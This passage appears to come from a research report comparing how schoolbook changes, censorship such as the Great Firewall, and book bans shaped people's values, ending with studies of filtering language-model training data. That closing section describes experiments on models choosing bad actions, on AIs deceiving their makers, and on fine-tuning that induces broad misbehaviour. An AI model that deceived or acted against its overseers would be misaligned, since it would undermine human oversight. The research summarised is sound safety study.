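Text supplied during use fills a gap more directly. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did poorly without the summary and well with it. The researchers found that circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use a supplied passage, so filtering and circuit breaking covered some of each other's weaknesses. They also note that when a search engine can find the dangerous passage, a person can read it without the model's help.

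Developers may sometimes want a gap that they can fill. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted scientists. Rathi and Radford propose training a separate version of the model further on the removed text for approved users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could restore the knowledge with a reasonable amount of extra training instead of starting again.

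## Did changing schoolbooks change what pupils valued?

Mildred Rutherford and the emperor who had the *Mencius* cut both expected pupils who studied different books to grow up with different loyalties, but neither had a good way to check. Researchers today can do better, because governments often change what schools teach in one region before another, and researchers can survey the pupils years later. Studies of such changes show that schools can alter what people believe well into adulthood. The effect of removal alone is harder to isolate, because schools usually replace what they remove.

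### Comparing pupils a year apart

American states set standards for what public school pupils should learn in science. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their standards and 15 reduced it. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2022), the economist Benjamin Arold used these changes to study how teaching evolution affected pupils later.

He could not simply compare adults from states with strong and weak standards, because those states also differ in religion, wealth and much else. Nor could he simply compare older people with younger ones, because opinions may be changing across the whole country. He combined the two comparisons. Suppose one state cuts evolution from its standards. Of the last pupils to start high school before the cut, 60% believe in evolution as adults, and of the first pupils to start after it, 58% do. In a state that changed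 nothing, belief rose from 60% to 63% between the same two year groups. The estimated effect of the cut is then

(58 − 60) − (63 − 60) = −5 percentage points.

This comparison works only if belief would have risen equally in both states without the cut. A state turning against science might both rewrite its standards and raise more sceptical children. Arold replies that the exact year of a change depended on accidents such as election dates and the terms of school board members, which last up to nine years in West Virginia. Florida's board voted 4–3 for fuller coverage in 2008, after a last-minute redraft changed "evolution" to "the scientific theory of evolution". In Texas, two proposals to make pupils study the supposed weaknesses of evolution failed by 8 votes to 7. In 2009 the board passed a milder version that left out the estimated age of the universe. Both states had Republican governors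 throughout.

Most pupils study evolution in their first year of high school, so those who started a year before the standards changed largely missed the change. Most teachers also seem to follow the standards. In a 2007 national survey, 88% of biology teachers agreed that they focused heavily on what pupils needed to know to meet them.

### Evolution in American classrooms

Arold measured the coverage of evolution in each state's standards with a score from 0 to 1 assigned by other researchers. Standards scored higher if they used the word "evolution", covered the evolution of humans as well as other species, and avoided creationist language. He then linked the scores to a national science test taken by 15,520 pupils in their last year of school, a survey of 1,801 adults under 40, and about 6.5 million responses to a large census survey. The table shows his estimates in percentage points.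 The third column shows the effect of going from a score of 0 to 1. The last two columns show separate estimates for states that cut coverage of evolution and states that expanded it.

| Outcome | Average | Full coverage instead of none | States that cut | States that expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly | 32% | +5.8 | −5.6 | +2.8 |
| Adults who believe humans developed from earlier animals | 58% | +33.3 | −27.4 | +19.8 |
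| Adults who work in the life sciences | 0.15% | +0.035 | −0.036 | +0.007 |

Few people work in the life sciences, so the small rise in such jobs is 23% of the average. Most of the rise came from biology. These figures are from the 2022 working paper. The 2024 version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, also titled *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, reports the same three effects.

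The 33-point effect on belief is for a change from no coverage to full coverage, which hardly any state made. The average expansion raised the score by 0.36, while the average cut lowered it by only 0.13, and eight of the fifteen cuts were of 0.07 or less. Texas's score fell by 0.18, so the main estimate implies that belief among its pupils would fall by about 6 points. The direction of the effect is also much more certain than its size. The survey was small for this purpose, the margin of error runs from roughly 12 to 54 points, and the estimate moved between 26 and 63 points when Arold changed the method or the sample.

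The study's separate estimates for cuts in coverage come closest to testing removal. All three were statistically significant, while none of the three for expansions was. This does not prove that cutting a subject has more effect than adding it, because the margins of error overlap widely. When Arold left out the people with the most and the least coverage, expansions also clearly raised knowledge and belief. The effects of cuts appeared soon after the change, while those of expansions built up gradually, possibly because a teacher can drop a topic at once but may need years to learn to teach it well.

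The cuts sometimes came with additions. A state's score fell if it removed evolution or added creationist phrases, and reviewers found that Texas had done both. Some pupils may have stopped believing in evolution because they never learned the evidence for it, and others because a teacher gave them reasons to doubt it.

Arold found no effect on religion or politics. He checked thirteen measures of religious life, including belief in God, prayer and churchgoing, and seventeen political ones, including views on abortion, guns and same-sex marriage. His estimate for the average of the political measures was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 10 points either way, which rules out a large shift but not a modest one. Pupils' knowledge of other scientific subjects didn't change either.

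The lessons therefore changed whether pupils believed in evolution without noticeably changing their religious or political outlook, even though American adults who reject evolution are, on average, more religious and more conservative than those who accept it. On this evidence, a school board that cut evolution to protect pupils' faith would have made them less likely to believe in evolution but no more likely to go to church. Adding evolution to make pupils more liberal would not have worked either.

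The effect on careers is harder to classify. Choosing a job can reveal what a person values, but a knowledge gap is enough to explain the result, because a pupil who has barely heard of evolution may not know that one idea connects all of biology.

The effect also varied with pupils' religious upbringing. In *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* (2022), Arold reports an effect on belief of 44.6 points for people raised as mainline Protestants and 17.6 points for those from evangelical families. He thinks children are harder to persuade when their families already hold firm views on a subject. The survey included only 171 people from evangelical families, so the exact difference is uncertain.

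### A new politics course in China

The Chinese government was more open about wanting to change pupils' values. In a 2001 document preparing a school curriculum reform, the Ministry of Education said education should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". One writer of the new high school politics textbooks expected them to influence an entire generation.

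The provinces introduced the new books between 2004 and 2010, each starting with the pupils who entered high school that year. Pupils who had started a year earlier kept the old course for all three years and took a university entrance exam on the old material. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared neighbouring year groups, much as Arold did later. Nearly 95% of the students picked out the textbook cover that the researchers expected for the student's home province and starting year.

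Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of democracy without limits. They were more sceptical of unrestricted free markets. The new textbooks taught all of these views.

The reform did not achieve all of the government's aims. The government wanted students to have a sense of national identity that included China's ethnic minorities, but their views moved only slightly in that direction, too little to distinguish from chance. It also wanted students to care more about the environment, but their views moved the other way. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted.

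These failures make the successes easier to believe, because students who were only repeating the approved answers would have done so on the environment too. The researchers also worded their questions so they didn't look like an exam.

Cantoni and colleagues call the evidence on behaviour mixed. Students of the new course were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, as one might expect of people who distrust markets. They were no more likely to have worked with members of ethnic minorities. They were slightly more active in politics, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Students in Beijing had few chances to be politically active, and the first-year students had never been able to vote there. In a separate survey of older people across Asia, those who trusted local officials were less likely to demonstrate or refuse to pay taxes. But people may trust officials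 for reasons that also make them less likely to protest, so the survey doesn't show that raising trust through a textbook would have the same effect.

The study has other limits. Peking University takes some of the best students in the country, who had probably learned their textbooks unusually well. They were also still at university, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted as long as those Arold found. The provinces did not adopt the books in random order, since each had to train its teachers first.

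Cantoni and colleagues found little sign that students discounted the course or turned against it, although they had thought beforehand that this might happen. Reactance was plausible because Chinese students know that the Communist Party shapes their schoolbooks, and they can find other views online. But new pupils got a new book with no announcement that the old one had been withdrawn, so few would have felt that they had lost anything.

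The government substituted new material on a large scale, replacing a whole three-year course. The attitudes that changed match what the new books actively taught, though removing old passages may also have contributed.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Cantoni and colleagues mention Nazi Germany as a striking case in which schooling and beliefs changed together, but it is hard to tell whether the schools were the cause. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied that case in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015). They compared Germans' opinions of Jews by year of birth, using 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 people.

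Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions. The share was two to three times as high among Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime as in the population as a whole. People born in the 1920s and 1930s also had much worse opinions of Jews on average, even though they had since lived for half a century or more in a country that had publicly rejected what their teachers told them.

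Besides attending school, these children belonged to the Hitler Youth, listened to Nazi radio and watched Nazi films, and many lived through the war. Everyone of the same age went through this at the same time, so the study has no comparison group of similar children who used different textbooks. It therefore measures the effect of the whole upbringing. The regime removed some influences by dismissing Jewish teachers and banning Jewish authors, but the main change was constant hateful propaganda. The upbringing is best described as addition on an enormous scale, with some substitution.

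The indoctrination increased antisemitism most among people from districts where voters had supported antisemitic parties before the First World War. Parents and neighbours there were more likely to repeat what the teacher said, or at least not to contradict it.

In both countries, schools seem to have had more influence when parents offered little resistance and pupils did not already fully share the view being taught. This may explain why Arold found that lessons had most effect on people from moderate homes, while Nazi schooling had most effect in antisemitic districts. Evangelical parents often contradicted the biology teacher, while parents in the antisemitic districts tended to agree with the Nazi teacher. Children from non-religious homes in Arold's study, whose parents presumably accepted evolution, changed less than mainline Protestants, probably because most of them would have believed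 in it anyway.

### When religion lessons became optional

A newer study comes closer to testing what happens when schools stop teaching a set of values. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all West German pupils had to attend Catholic or Protestant religion lessons, with teachers approved by the churches. By the end of high school, a pupil had typically spent about 1,000 hours in these lessons, compared with 240 in physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states let pupils choose a course in ethics instead.

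The churches had pushed for this change. After the student protests of 1968, more and more pupils in the cities were dropping religion classes to get free time, and the churches hoped fewer would do so if they had to take another class instead.

*Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combined three surveys with up to 58,000 observations of adults who had started school between 1950 and 2004. It compared year groups within each German state before and after pupils were allowed to take ethics instead of religious education. Those who had the choice were less religious as adults by 7% of a standard deviation. If 100 people were ranked from most to least religious, that would move someone in the middle back by about three places. They also prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to a church, which in Germany means paying a tax.

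The effect is small, but few pupils left the religion class. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the share taking ethics rose from 6% to 21% over 17 years. If the whole effect had come from a fifth of the pupils, each would have become less religious by about 0.35 standard deviations. That is probably too high, because Arold and colleagues think the change also affected pupils who stayed in religion class. Religion lessons now had to compete with ethics, and schools modernised them. Bavaria's 1967 Catholic curriculum mentioned no non-Christian religions, while the 1979 curriculum had a section on them. Pupils also saw that it was officially acceptable not to be religious.

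The researchers found no change in the other values they measured. People who had the choice were as trusting, as likely to volunteer and as interested in politics as earlier year groups. But they worked and earned more, and had fewer children. The ethics course still taught values, so the study cannot show what would have happened if schools had let pupils go home instead.

The states reduced religious teaching, and pupils grew up less religious as a result. This looks like a real change of disposition rather than a loss of knowledge, since adults who stop praying or going to church usually still know how. The earlier lessons had included practice as well as information, and the later curricula had less prayer and less literal reading of the Bible. This fits Plato's view that repeated imitation turns into character.

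### Sex education that left out contraception

From the late 1990s, a US federal programme funded courses meant to change young people's behaviour partly by leaving something out. The courses taught them to abstain from sex until marriage, and were funded on condition that they did not promote contraception. Supporters thought teaching teenagers about condoms would suggest that adults expected them to have sex. Critics feared that pupils would have sex anyway and take fewer precautions.

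In *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (2007), Christopher Trenholm and colleagues at the research organisation Mathematica tested four abstinence courses with 2,057 young people. They used a lottery to assign each participant to either a course or only the usual local services. This avoids most of the problems in studies of textbook reforms, because on average the two groups differ only in the course. They surveyed the participants four to six years after the courses began, when most were in their middle or late teens.

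The courses had no visible effect on behaviour. In both groups, 49% had never had sex, and the rest had first had sex at an average age of 14.9. Their numbers of partners were also similar across the two groups. A study of this size could have missed a difference of three or four percentage points but would almost certainly have detected one of ten.

Young people who had taken the courses were also no more likely to have had unprotected sex, which had been the critics' main fear. Their beliefs about condoms did differ somewhat. Fewer thought that condoms usually prevent sexually transmitted diseases, and more thought that condoms never do.

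That last belief is false, but pupils may have picked it up from what the courses said about condoms rather than from what they left out. The courses could discuss condoms as long as they did not promote them, and a lesson that dwells on how condoms fail can leave pupils with too low an opinion of them. The comparison group also got whatever health lessons their schools offered, which did not always cover contraception well. The trial therefore tested adding an abstinence course more than removing a contraception course. It is strong evidence that these four courses did not delay sex, but weaker evidence about what pupils lose when a school teaches nothing about condoms.

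### Taught or left out?

| Study | What schools changed | Type of change | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arold | Coverage of evolution | Removal in some states, addition in others, some substitution | Knowledge, belief in evolution, work in the life sciences | Religion, politics |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Politics textbooks | Substitution | Trust in officials, views on democracy and markets, investing | National identity, political activity |
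| Voigtländer and Voth | Schooling, along with all other propaganda | Mostly addition | Antisemitic beliefs | – |
| Arold and colleagues | Compulsory religion lessons | Partial removal, with substitution | Religious belief and practice | Trust, volunteering, political interest |
| Trenholm and colleagues | Sex education | Addition, with an omission | Beliefs about condoms | Sexual behaviour |

Arold's study is the best evidence for the view that omission narrows knowledge and the beliefs that depend on it. Pupils who were taught less about evolution knew less about it and were less likely to believe in it, but the effect seems to have gone no further. Attitudes to governments and to other people also changed in China and Nazi Germany, where the state taught the attitudes it wanted at length, with the help of exams or youth movements.

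The amount of teaching could explain part of this contrast. A typical American biology teacher spent perhaps a week or two of lessons on evolution, while the Chinese politics course lasted three years. Removing much more material might have changed more than one belief. But the German religion lessons took up far more time than either, and when most pupils were free to drop them, the average effect was modest and did not extend to trust or volunteering.

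The German study is still the best evidence here that removing material can change a disposition. But the states had reduced lessons that encouraged religion, and pupils became less religious. None of these five studies directly tests the expurgator's usual hope that removing an example of vice will make readers better, or at least no worse. Biology chapters and explanations of how to use a condom are not examples of vice. The abstinence courses came closest to a test, since their supporters regarded talk of contraception as a kind of encouragement, but pupils' behaviour stayed the same.

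If these results apply to Rutherford's campaign, keeping books out of schools would mainly have affected what pupils believed about the cause of the war, while their affection for the Confederacy would have come from adults teaching them in praise of it. This is only an inference from results on other subjects, mostly from other countries, and the pupils' parents may have influenced them more than any textbook did.

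Researchers would need at least three groups of pupils to separate the effect of removing a passage from the effect of teaching something in its place. One group would read the full text, another would read it without the passage, and a third would read it with a replacement. If the second and third groups ended up with the same values, the replacement would have had no additional effect on them. Schools hardly ever provide this comparison, because a teacher who drops a topic has to fill the time with something else. Such comparisons are easier to find outside the classroom, where a censor can block a book or website and leave people to choose what to do instead.

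## Did withholding passages, books and websites change what readers valued?

Two economists lifted a government's website block for some students in Beijing but not others, to see who changed. We can learn more about the effects of withholding text from their experiment than from the other cases here, which are a wave of American library bans, a survey of teenage readers and a Bible cut for enslaved people in the Caribbean.

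### Getting past the Great Firewall

The Chinese government blocks foreign websites with a system called the Great Firewall. In the mid-2010s it blocked Google, YouTube, Facebook and nine of the world's twenty most popular news sites. People could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool, which no Chinese law explicitly regulated at the time. Some of these tools were free and others cost up to $25 a month, but only an estimated 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

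Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, investigated why so few people bothered, and what the blocked information would do to those who read it. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. Of these, 331 already used such a tool, and the researchers followed them for comparison. They assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

| Group | Students | Free access | Encouragement to read foreign news |
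|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Students given access got 18 months' free use of one of the best tools for bypassing censorship, which took less than a minute to set up. Encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. For the next two, Chen and Yang set four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. One quiz was about how much of China's underground water was polluted. The students who had encouragement but no access could not open the site. Their opinions hardly differed from those of the control group, which suggests that encouragement alone had little effect.

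The tool recorded about 1.5 billion clicks on foreign websites. Students also took surveys at the start, after six months and after eighteen months, and 1,372 of the original 1,807 completed the last one. Students dropped out at similar rates in every group.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students in that group activated the tool, whereas 86% of students who won a free video-streaming subscription activated the subscription within a week. Regular users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly looked at foreign news, and that share did not grow over the months.

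Fear of the government was probably not the main reason, since the students had agreed to let the tool log their activity and most still used it to visit pornographic sites. Newsletters telling them that the news sites existed had no visible effect, but small payments did. While the quizzes ran, encouraged students who had activated the tool averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. The newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its site. The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their time on the site more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies.

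### What the students learned and what they came to think

By the last survey, more than a year after the encouragement ended, the students who had received both treatments knew more about politics. On seven questions about recent events that the Chinese media had not covered, they averaged about 0.9 more correct answers than other students. They did no better on events that those media had covered. They were also more likely to say they had heard of earlier protests, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, but almost nobody in any group said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

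Their opinions also changed. On scales from 0 to 10, they trusted the central government about 1.6 points less than other students, and rated its economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower. They were more likely to think that China's institutions needed fundamental change and that it was important to live in a democracy. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with about 21% of other students who planned to. But they were no more likely to join protests or vote in local elections.

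When Chen and Yang ranked the students on all these outcomes together, the median student with both treatments rose from the 47th percentile at the start to about the 56th at the end (a 2018 draft gives the 55th). They also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people without a given attitude who adopt it because of what they read:

persuasion rate = rise in the share who hold the attitude ÷ share who did not hold it before

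The rise applies to students who used the access. If 60% of them did not already hold an attitude and reading made it 27 percentage points more common, the rate would be 27 ÷ 60 = 45%. Across all outcomes, the median rate was 44.8%, with a standard error of 9 points. Chen and Yang note that this is higher than the rate for the new politics textbooks that Cantoni and his colleagues studied among very similar students.

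Students might have hidden their real opinions, so the researchers tested for this at the start. They showed half the students four harmless statements and a fifth, "I completely trust the central government of China". These students reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal an answer to the fifth. The totals implied that 69.7% did not completely trust the government. When the researchers asked the other half directly, 68.9% said they did not. Students therefore seem to have answered honestly, at least about trust.

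New knowledge could explain much of the change without any change in values. Someone who has always disliked corruption will trust officials less after reading about a corrupt one, and someone who expects slower growth may want to study abroad. It is harder to explain that way why students placed more importance on democracy and reported slightly more willingness to stand up for the weak. These changes are closer to changes in disposition, but the evidence for them is survey answers, and the students took no more part in politics than before.

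Reading foreign news did not always make the students more accurate. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at 3,046, below its level at the time, but it rose to 3,307. They also overestimated American economic growth by more than other students did. The *New York Times* had given them facts that the censors had withheld, but also its own slant or mood.

### What this implies about the earlier censorship

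Students who had grown up behind the Great Firewall thought less of their government after reading news it had blocked. More than 99% had already known about the censorship, so knowing that something was missing had not been enough for them to correct for it. Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship worked, and the students' change of opinion is good evidence that blocking news can affect attitudes as well as knowledge.

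But the experiment gave a foreign newspaper to students who already got Chinese news, much of it shaped by state propaganda. It did not compare people who had lost foreign news with people who had always had it. The students' earlier opinions may have come from what the Chinese news told them as well as from what it left out, and reading a rival account could have weakened both influences.

The access-only group is a more direct test of the block, and lifting it changed almost nothing. These students might not have cared about foreign news even without censorship, or years of censorship might have taught them to do without it. Yang leans towards the second explanation in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), suggesting that growing up with a blocked internet may itself reduce demand for what is missing. Students came to value foreign news more once they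 had tried it after the quizzes, which partly supports him. A full test would need similar students who had grown up with an open internet.

The long-standing block does not seem to have made students much more eager to read what was banned, but a new block sometimes did. When the Great Firewall cut off *The Economist* in April 2016, students in the study who noticed spent significantly more time reading it. A censor may therefore face the most resistance in the first weeks, and much less from people who never had the text and don't miss it.

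Readers could also have spread the news to others. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if their roommate was reading foreign news and knew about it. Chen and Yang used this to simulate how many of all students could answer a question about the Panama Papers. In the simulation, giving everyone free access raised the share by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30, to 98%.

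The participants were mostly students at one of China's top universities, in two unusually eventful years, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere. The experiment also did not include the 331 who already had a way around the block. They were richer, better connected and more interested in foreign news than the rest, so the Great Firewall had the least effect on the people who most wanted to get past it.

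### Borrowing after a library ban

American school districts and public libraries removed or restricted hundreds of titles in 2021 and 2022, often books about race, gender or sexuality. Each ban applied to only one district or library, but news of it could spread much further. In *Book Bans in American Libraries* (2025), Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues used monthly borrowing figures from 38 states to test whether the bans reduced or increased reading.

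The researchers focused on 25 titles that libraries or schools had banned more than five times. They compared borrowing before and after each title's first ban with borrowing of 349 other books that had been about equally popular. In the six months after the first ban, borrowing of the banned titles rose by 12% relative to the others. It rose by 11% even in states with no bans.

The other 443 banned books in their data showed no change. Among the 25, the whole increase came from books by less established authors and books that got a lot of attention on Twitter. This looks more like free advertising than reactance. Readers who had never heard of a book had not lost a freedom they valued, and many of them lived where it was still on the shelf. There may also have been few extra readers. By a rough estimate from an outside sales tool, Amazon's sales of such a book would have risen from about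 90 copies a month to about 360.

The researchers also looked at the Seattle Public Library, which records borrowers' age groups. After bans elsewhere in the country, children in Seattle borrowed the banned titles about 19% more than comparable books. Most of the increase came from children who had not borrowed books on race or gender identity in the first half of 2021.

A second study found a smaller effect. Spoon reports in *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that bans had little effect on Google searches for the targeted books or on their sales. The two results are compatible, because most banned books in the borrowing data got no boost either.

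The borrowing figures were state totals, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not see whether pupils in the schools that removed a book read it less, found it elsewhere or had never wanted it. A child with no money and no other library nearby might well have lost access to the book even as readers in Seattle discovered it. Borrowing figures also don't measure values, since a reader may give up after ten pages or disagree with the book. They do show that a local ban can increase a book's total readership, which is the opposite of what the ban's supporters want.

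### Teenagers who read challenged books

People who want a book removed usually assume that reading it does harm. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson looked for signs of such harm in *Is reading “banned” books associated with behavior problems in young readers?* (2014). According to ProQuest (2018), he studied 12- to 18-year-olds from a small Texas city and used a list of 30 books that Americans had most often tried to remove from libraries over the previous decade.

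The participants answered questions about their families, mental health, delinquent behaviour, and how often they volunteered, gave to charity or took part in elections. Their carers described their behaviour and reported their grades, as Pacific Standard's *The Not So Horrible Consequences of Reading Banned Books* explains. Young people who had read more of the listed books were no more likely to have committed violent or nonviolent crimes, and their grades were no different. They did more volunteering and other civic activity. However, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that a small group of girls who read a great many of these books had high levels of mental health problems.

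The study can't show whether the books caused any of this. Public-spirited teenagers may be drawn to serious novels, and unhappy ones may look for characters who share their troubles. Parents who let a child read anything may also differ from other parents in ways that affect behaviour. One small city is a narrow sample, and a list of challenged books includes very different kinds of book. ArtsHub's *Banned books, good boys and sad girls* cites *Harry Potter*, challenged for its occult themes, and *Thirteen Reasons Why*, challenged for its references to drugs.

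The results are still evidence against the claim that these books turn teenagers into criminals, because a strong effect of that kind would probably have shown up in the comparison. They are weaker evidence against the worry that the books harm a few vulnerable readers. Ferguson studied young people who had read the books, so his results don't show what removing them does. To learn that, he would have had to compare pupils at schools that kept the books with similar pupils at schools that removed them.

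### A Bible for enslaved people

In 1807 the London firm of Law and Gilbert printed *Select parts of the Holy Bible*, now usually called the Slave Bible, a shortened King James Bible intended for enslaved people in Britain's Caribbean colonies. *Here’s how British missionaries omitted verses in the Bible* (Akhalbey, 2018) says the Missionary Society for the Conversion of Negro Slaves issued it. Nobody knows who chose the passages. Three copies are known to survive, at the universities of Glasgow and Oxford and at Fisk University in Nashville.

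According to Whyte's description of the Glasgow copy, *Select parts of the Holy Bible* (2020), the editors left out about 90% of the Old Testament and half of the New, and added nothing. Essence's *Abridged 'Slave' Bible Left Out Verses That Could Inspire Rebellion* reports that Anthony Schmidt, a curator at the Museum of the Bible in Washington, counted 232 chapters out of the usual 1,189. By comparison, Liu Sanwu had kept two thirds of the *Mencius*.

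The choice of passages suggests a political motive. Futility Closet's *The Slave Bible* (2019) notes that the book includes Joseph's enslavement in Egypt but not the story of Moses leading the Israelites to freedom. The editors also cut the verse in Galatians that says "there is neither bond nor free", all the Psalms, and the Book of Revelation, with its promise of a new world. Three years before the book was published, formerly enslaved people in Haiti had won independence from France, and British planters feared the same in their own colonies. Missionaries generally needed a planter's permission to teach on his estate, so the editors may have been trying to reassure slaveholders as well as to influence enslaved people. But cutting four fifths of the Bible also removed many genealogies and ritual laws, so not every omission needs a political explanation.

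The Slave Bible's editors added nothing, so it is closer to pure removal than any of the school reforms. But they cut so much that advice to servants to obey their masters takes up a larger share of it than of the full Bible. Heavily filtering a training corpus has a similar effect, because each kind of text that survives makes up more of what the model learns from.

Christianity did not prevent slave revolts in the British colonies. In 1823 thousands of enslaved people rose in Demerara, now part of Guyana, and one of the leading figures was Quamina, the senior deacon of a mission chapel. At Christmas 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon and preacher in Jamaica, organised a strike that grew into a revolt of tens of thousands. Both men learned Christianity from missionaries outside the Church of England, who probably used ordinary Bibles.

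The revolts don't show that the cuts failed, or that the full text was as dangerous as the editors feared. No surviving record shows how many people read the Slave Bible or heard someone read from it, and most enslaved people had no chance to learn to read. Those who did hear it could also have learned about Moses from a preacher or a neighbour. To judge the cuts, a historian would need to compare estates that used the short Bible with similar estates that used the full one. Even that would be difficult, because planters who feared revolt might have been more likely both to insist on the short version and to punish dissent harshly. Enslaved people in the Caribbean also had reason enough to revolt without any book, and had done so long before most of them were Christians.

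### Removing a text and teaching another

Withholding a text can change a reader's values only if the reader would otherwise have read it, cannot get it elsewhere and would have been influenced by it. Most students in Beijing would not have read the foreign news, although it influenced those who did. In the United States, readers in most places could still get the banned books. Nobody can establish whether any of these three conditions held for the Slave Bible.

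Teaching avoids the first two problems, because a school can give every pupil a text and test them on it. That may be why reforms of lessons and textbooks changed opinions across whole year groups, while giving students open access to the internet changed hardly any. Once the students in Beijing read foreign news, the effect was at least as large as that of a new textbook. Censorship by blocking therefore depends heavily on readers' lack of interest, which a few small payments overcame.

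The evidence supports the limited claim that keeping critical news from people can help a government keep their trust. It gives no sign that withholding a text made anyone kinder or more honest. Unlike most of the students in Beijing, a language model would have read every page its developers removed if they had left it in the training data.

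## Does filtering training data change a model's dispositions?

Researchers can compare a model trained on full data with one trained on filtered data, but historians of the Slave Bible cannot compare its readers with readers of the full Bible in this way. In one experiment, removing most discussion of AI from the training data made a model less likely to choose bad actions. Removing harmful text more broadly has had little effect, and in some tests it has made models easier to misuse. Adding text about good conduct has usually had more effect than removing text.

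### Removing talk about AI

Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn to misbehave from text about treacherous machines. To test this, they compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text, and the filtered model on the pages that passed a blocklist, with some repeated to replace the 9.3% of pretraining text that had been removed. The blocklist removed any page that named an AI company or a famous fictional machine, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous".

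The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, an AI facing a high-stakes decision behaves badly, while in the other's it behaves well, often after considering the bad option and giving reasons against it.

The researchers then gave the models their 4,174 questions, each with two options, one of them bad. They drew 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents dealt with the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These held-out questions test whether a lesson carries over to situations the model has not read about. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

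| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9% | 6% |

The filter cut bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Ignorance alone would not cause this drop, because it would push the model toward random choices and a score of 50%, and the filtered model moved further from 50%. The bad examples had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones, perhaps because the web already contains many similar stories.

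It is less clear which of the missing pages mattered. The blocklist was most often triggered by technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". It removed pages about killer robots, but also a report on a public discussion of military ethics. Filtering therefore removed most of the corpus's material on AI, whether positive, negative or neutral.

The filtered model also did worse on a personality test, even though filtering had improved its answers about high-stakes decisions. One question asks whether it is all right to destroy somebody's business in revenge, and two of the four answers are vindictive. The filtered model gave more vindictive answers than the unfiltered one, and scored higher for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think its answers were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

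Good examples worked so well that the filter added little. A model trained with both made bad choices on 4% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for good examples alone. Tice and colleagues do not recommend this kind of filtering, since they judge the extra benefit too small to justify the work of filtering a huge corpus or the risk of losing useful text.

The team also tried 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the short invented documents. Most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, and the AIs in these stories seldom faced a serious temptation. But the short documents also resembled the test questions much more closely, which may be one reason they worked so well.

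### What the answers measure

A model's choice between two written options, with nothing at stake, is weak evidence of how it would act. A model that has read thousands of documents in which an AI declines to deceive its makers may have learned only which answer is approved. The held-out questions only partly address this worry, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions and both concern the dangers that AI safety researchers discuss. A better test would give a model tools, a long task and a chance to cheat, but models of this size can't manage such tasks.

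The scores may also include some confusion. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour whichever option came first. Asking every question in both orders does not remove the problem, because a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Suppose a model simply picks the first option on a fifth of the questions and makes bad choices on 31% of the rest. Its score would be

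0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%,

or about four points too high. Most of the prompts produced no more bias than this, so it could explain part of the filter's apparent benefit but not most of it.

Some evidence suggests that the test measures a real tendency. Tice and colleagues further trained their models on a kind of harmful advice that other researchers had found makes models behave badly on unrelated subjects. The models then scored much worse on the test, as they should if it detects bad tendencies.

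### What was left after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested models that received the invented documents only in midtraining. The table shows bad choices on the matched questions. For the last column, the researchers told the model in its instructions that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

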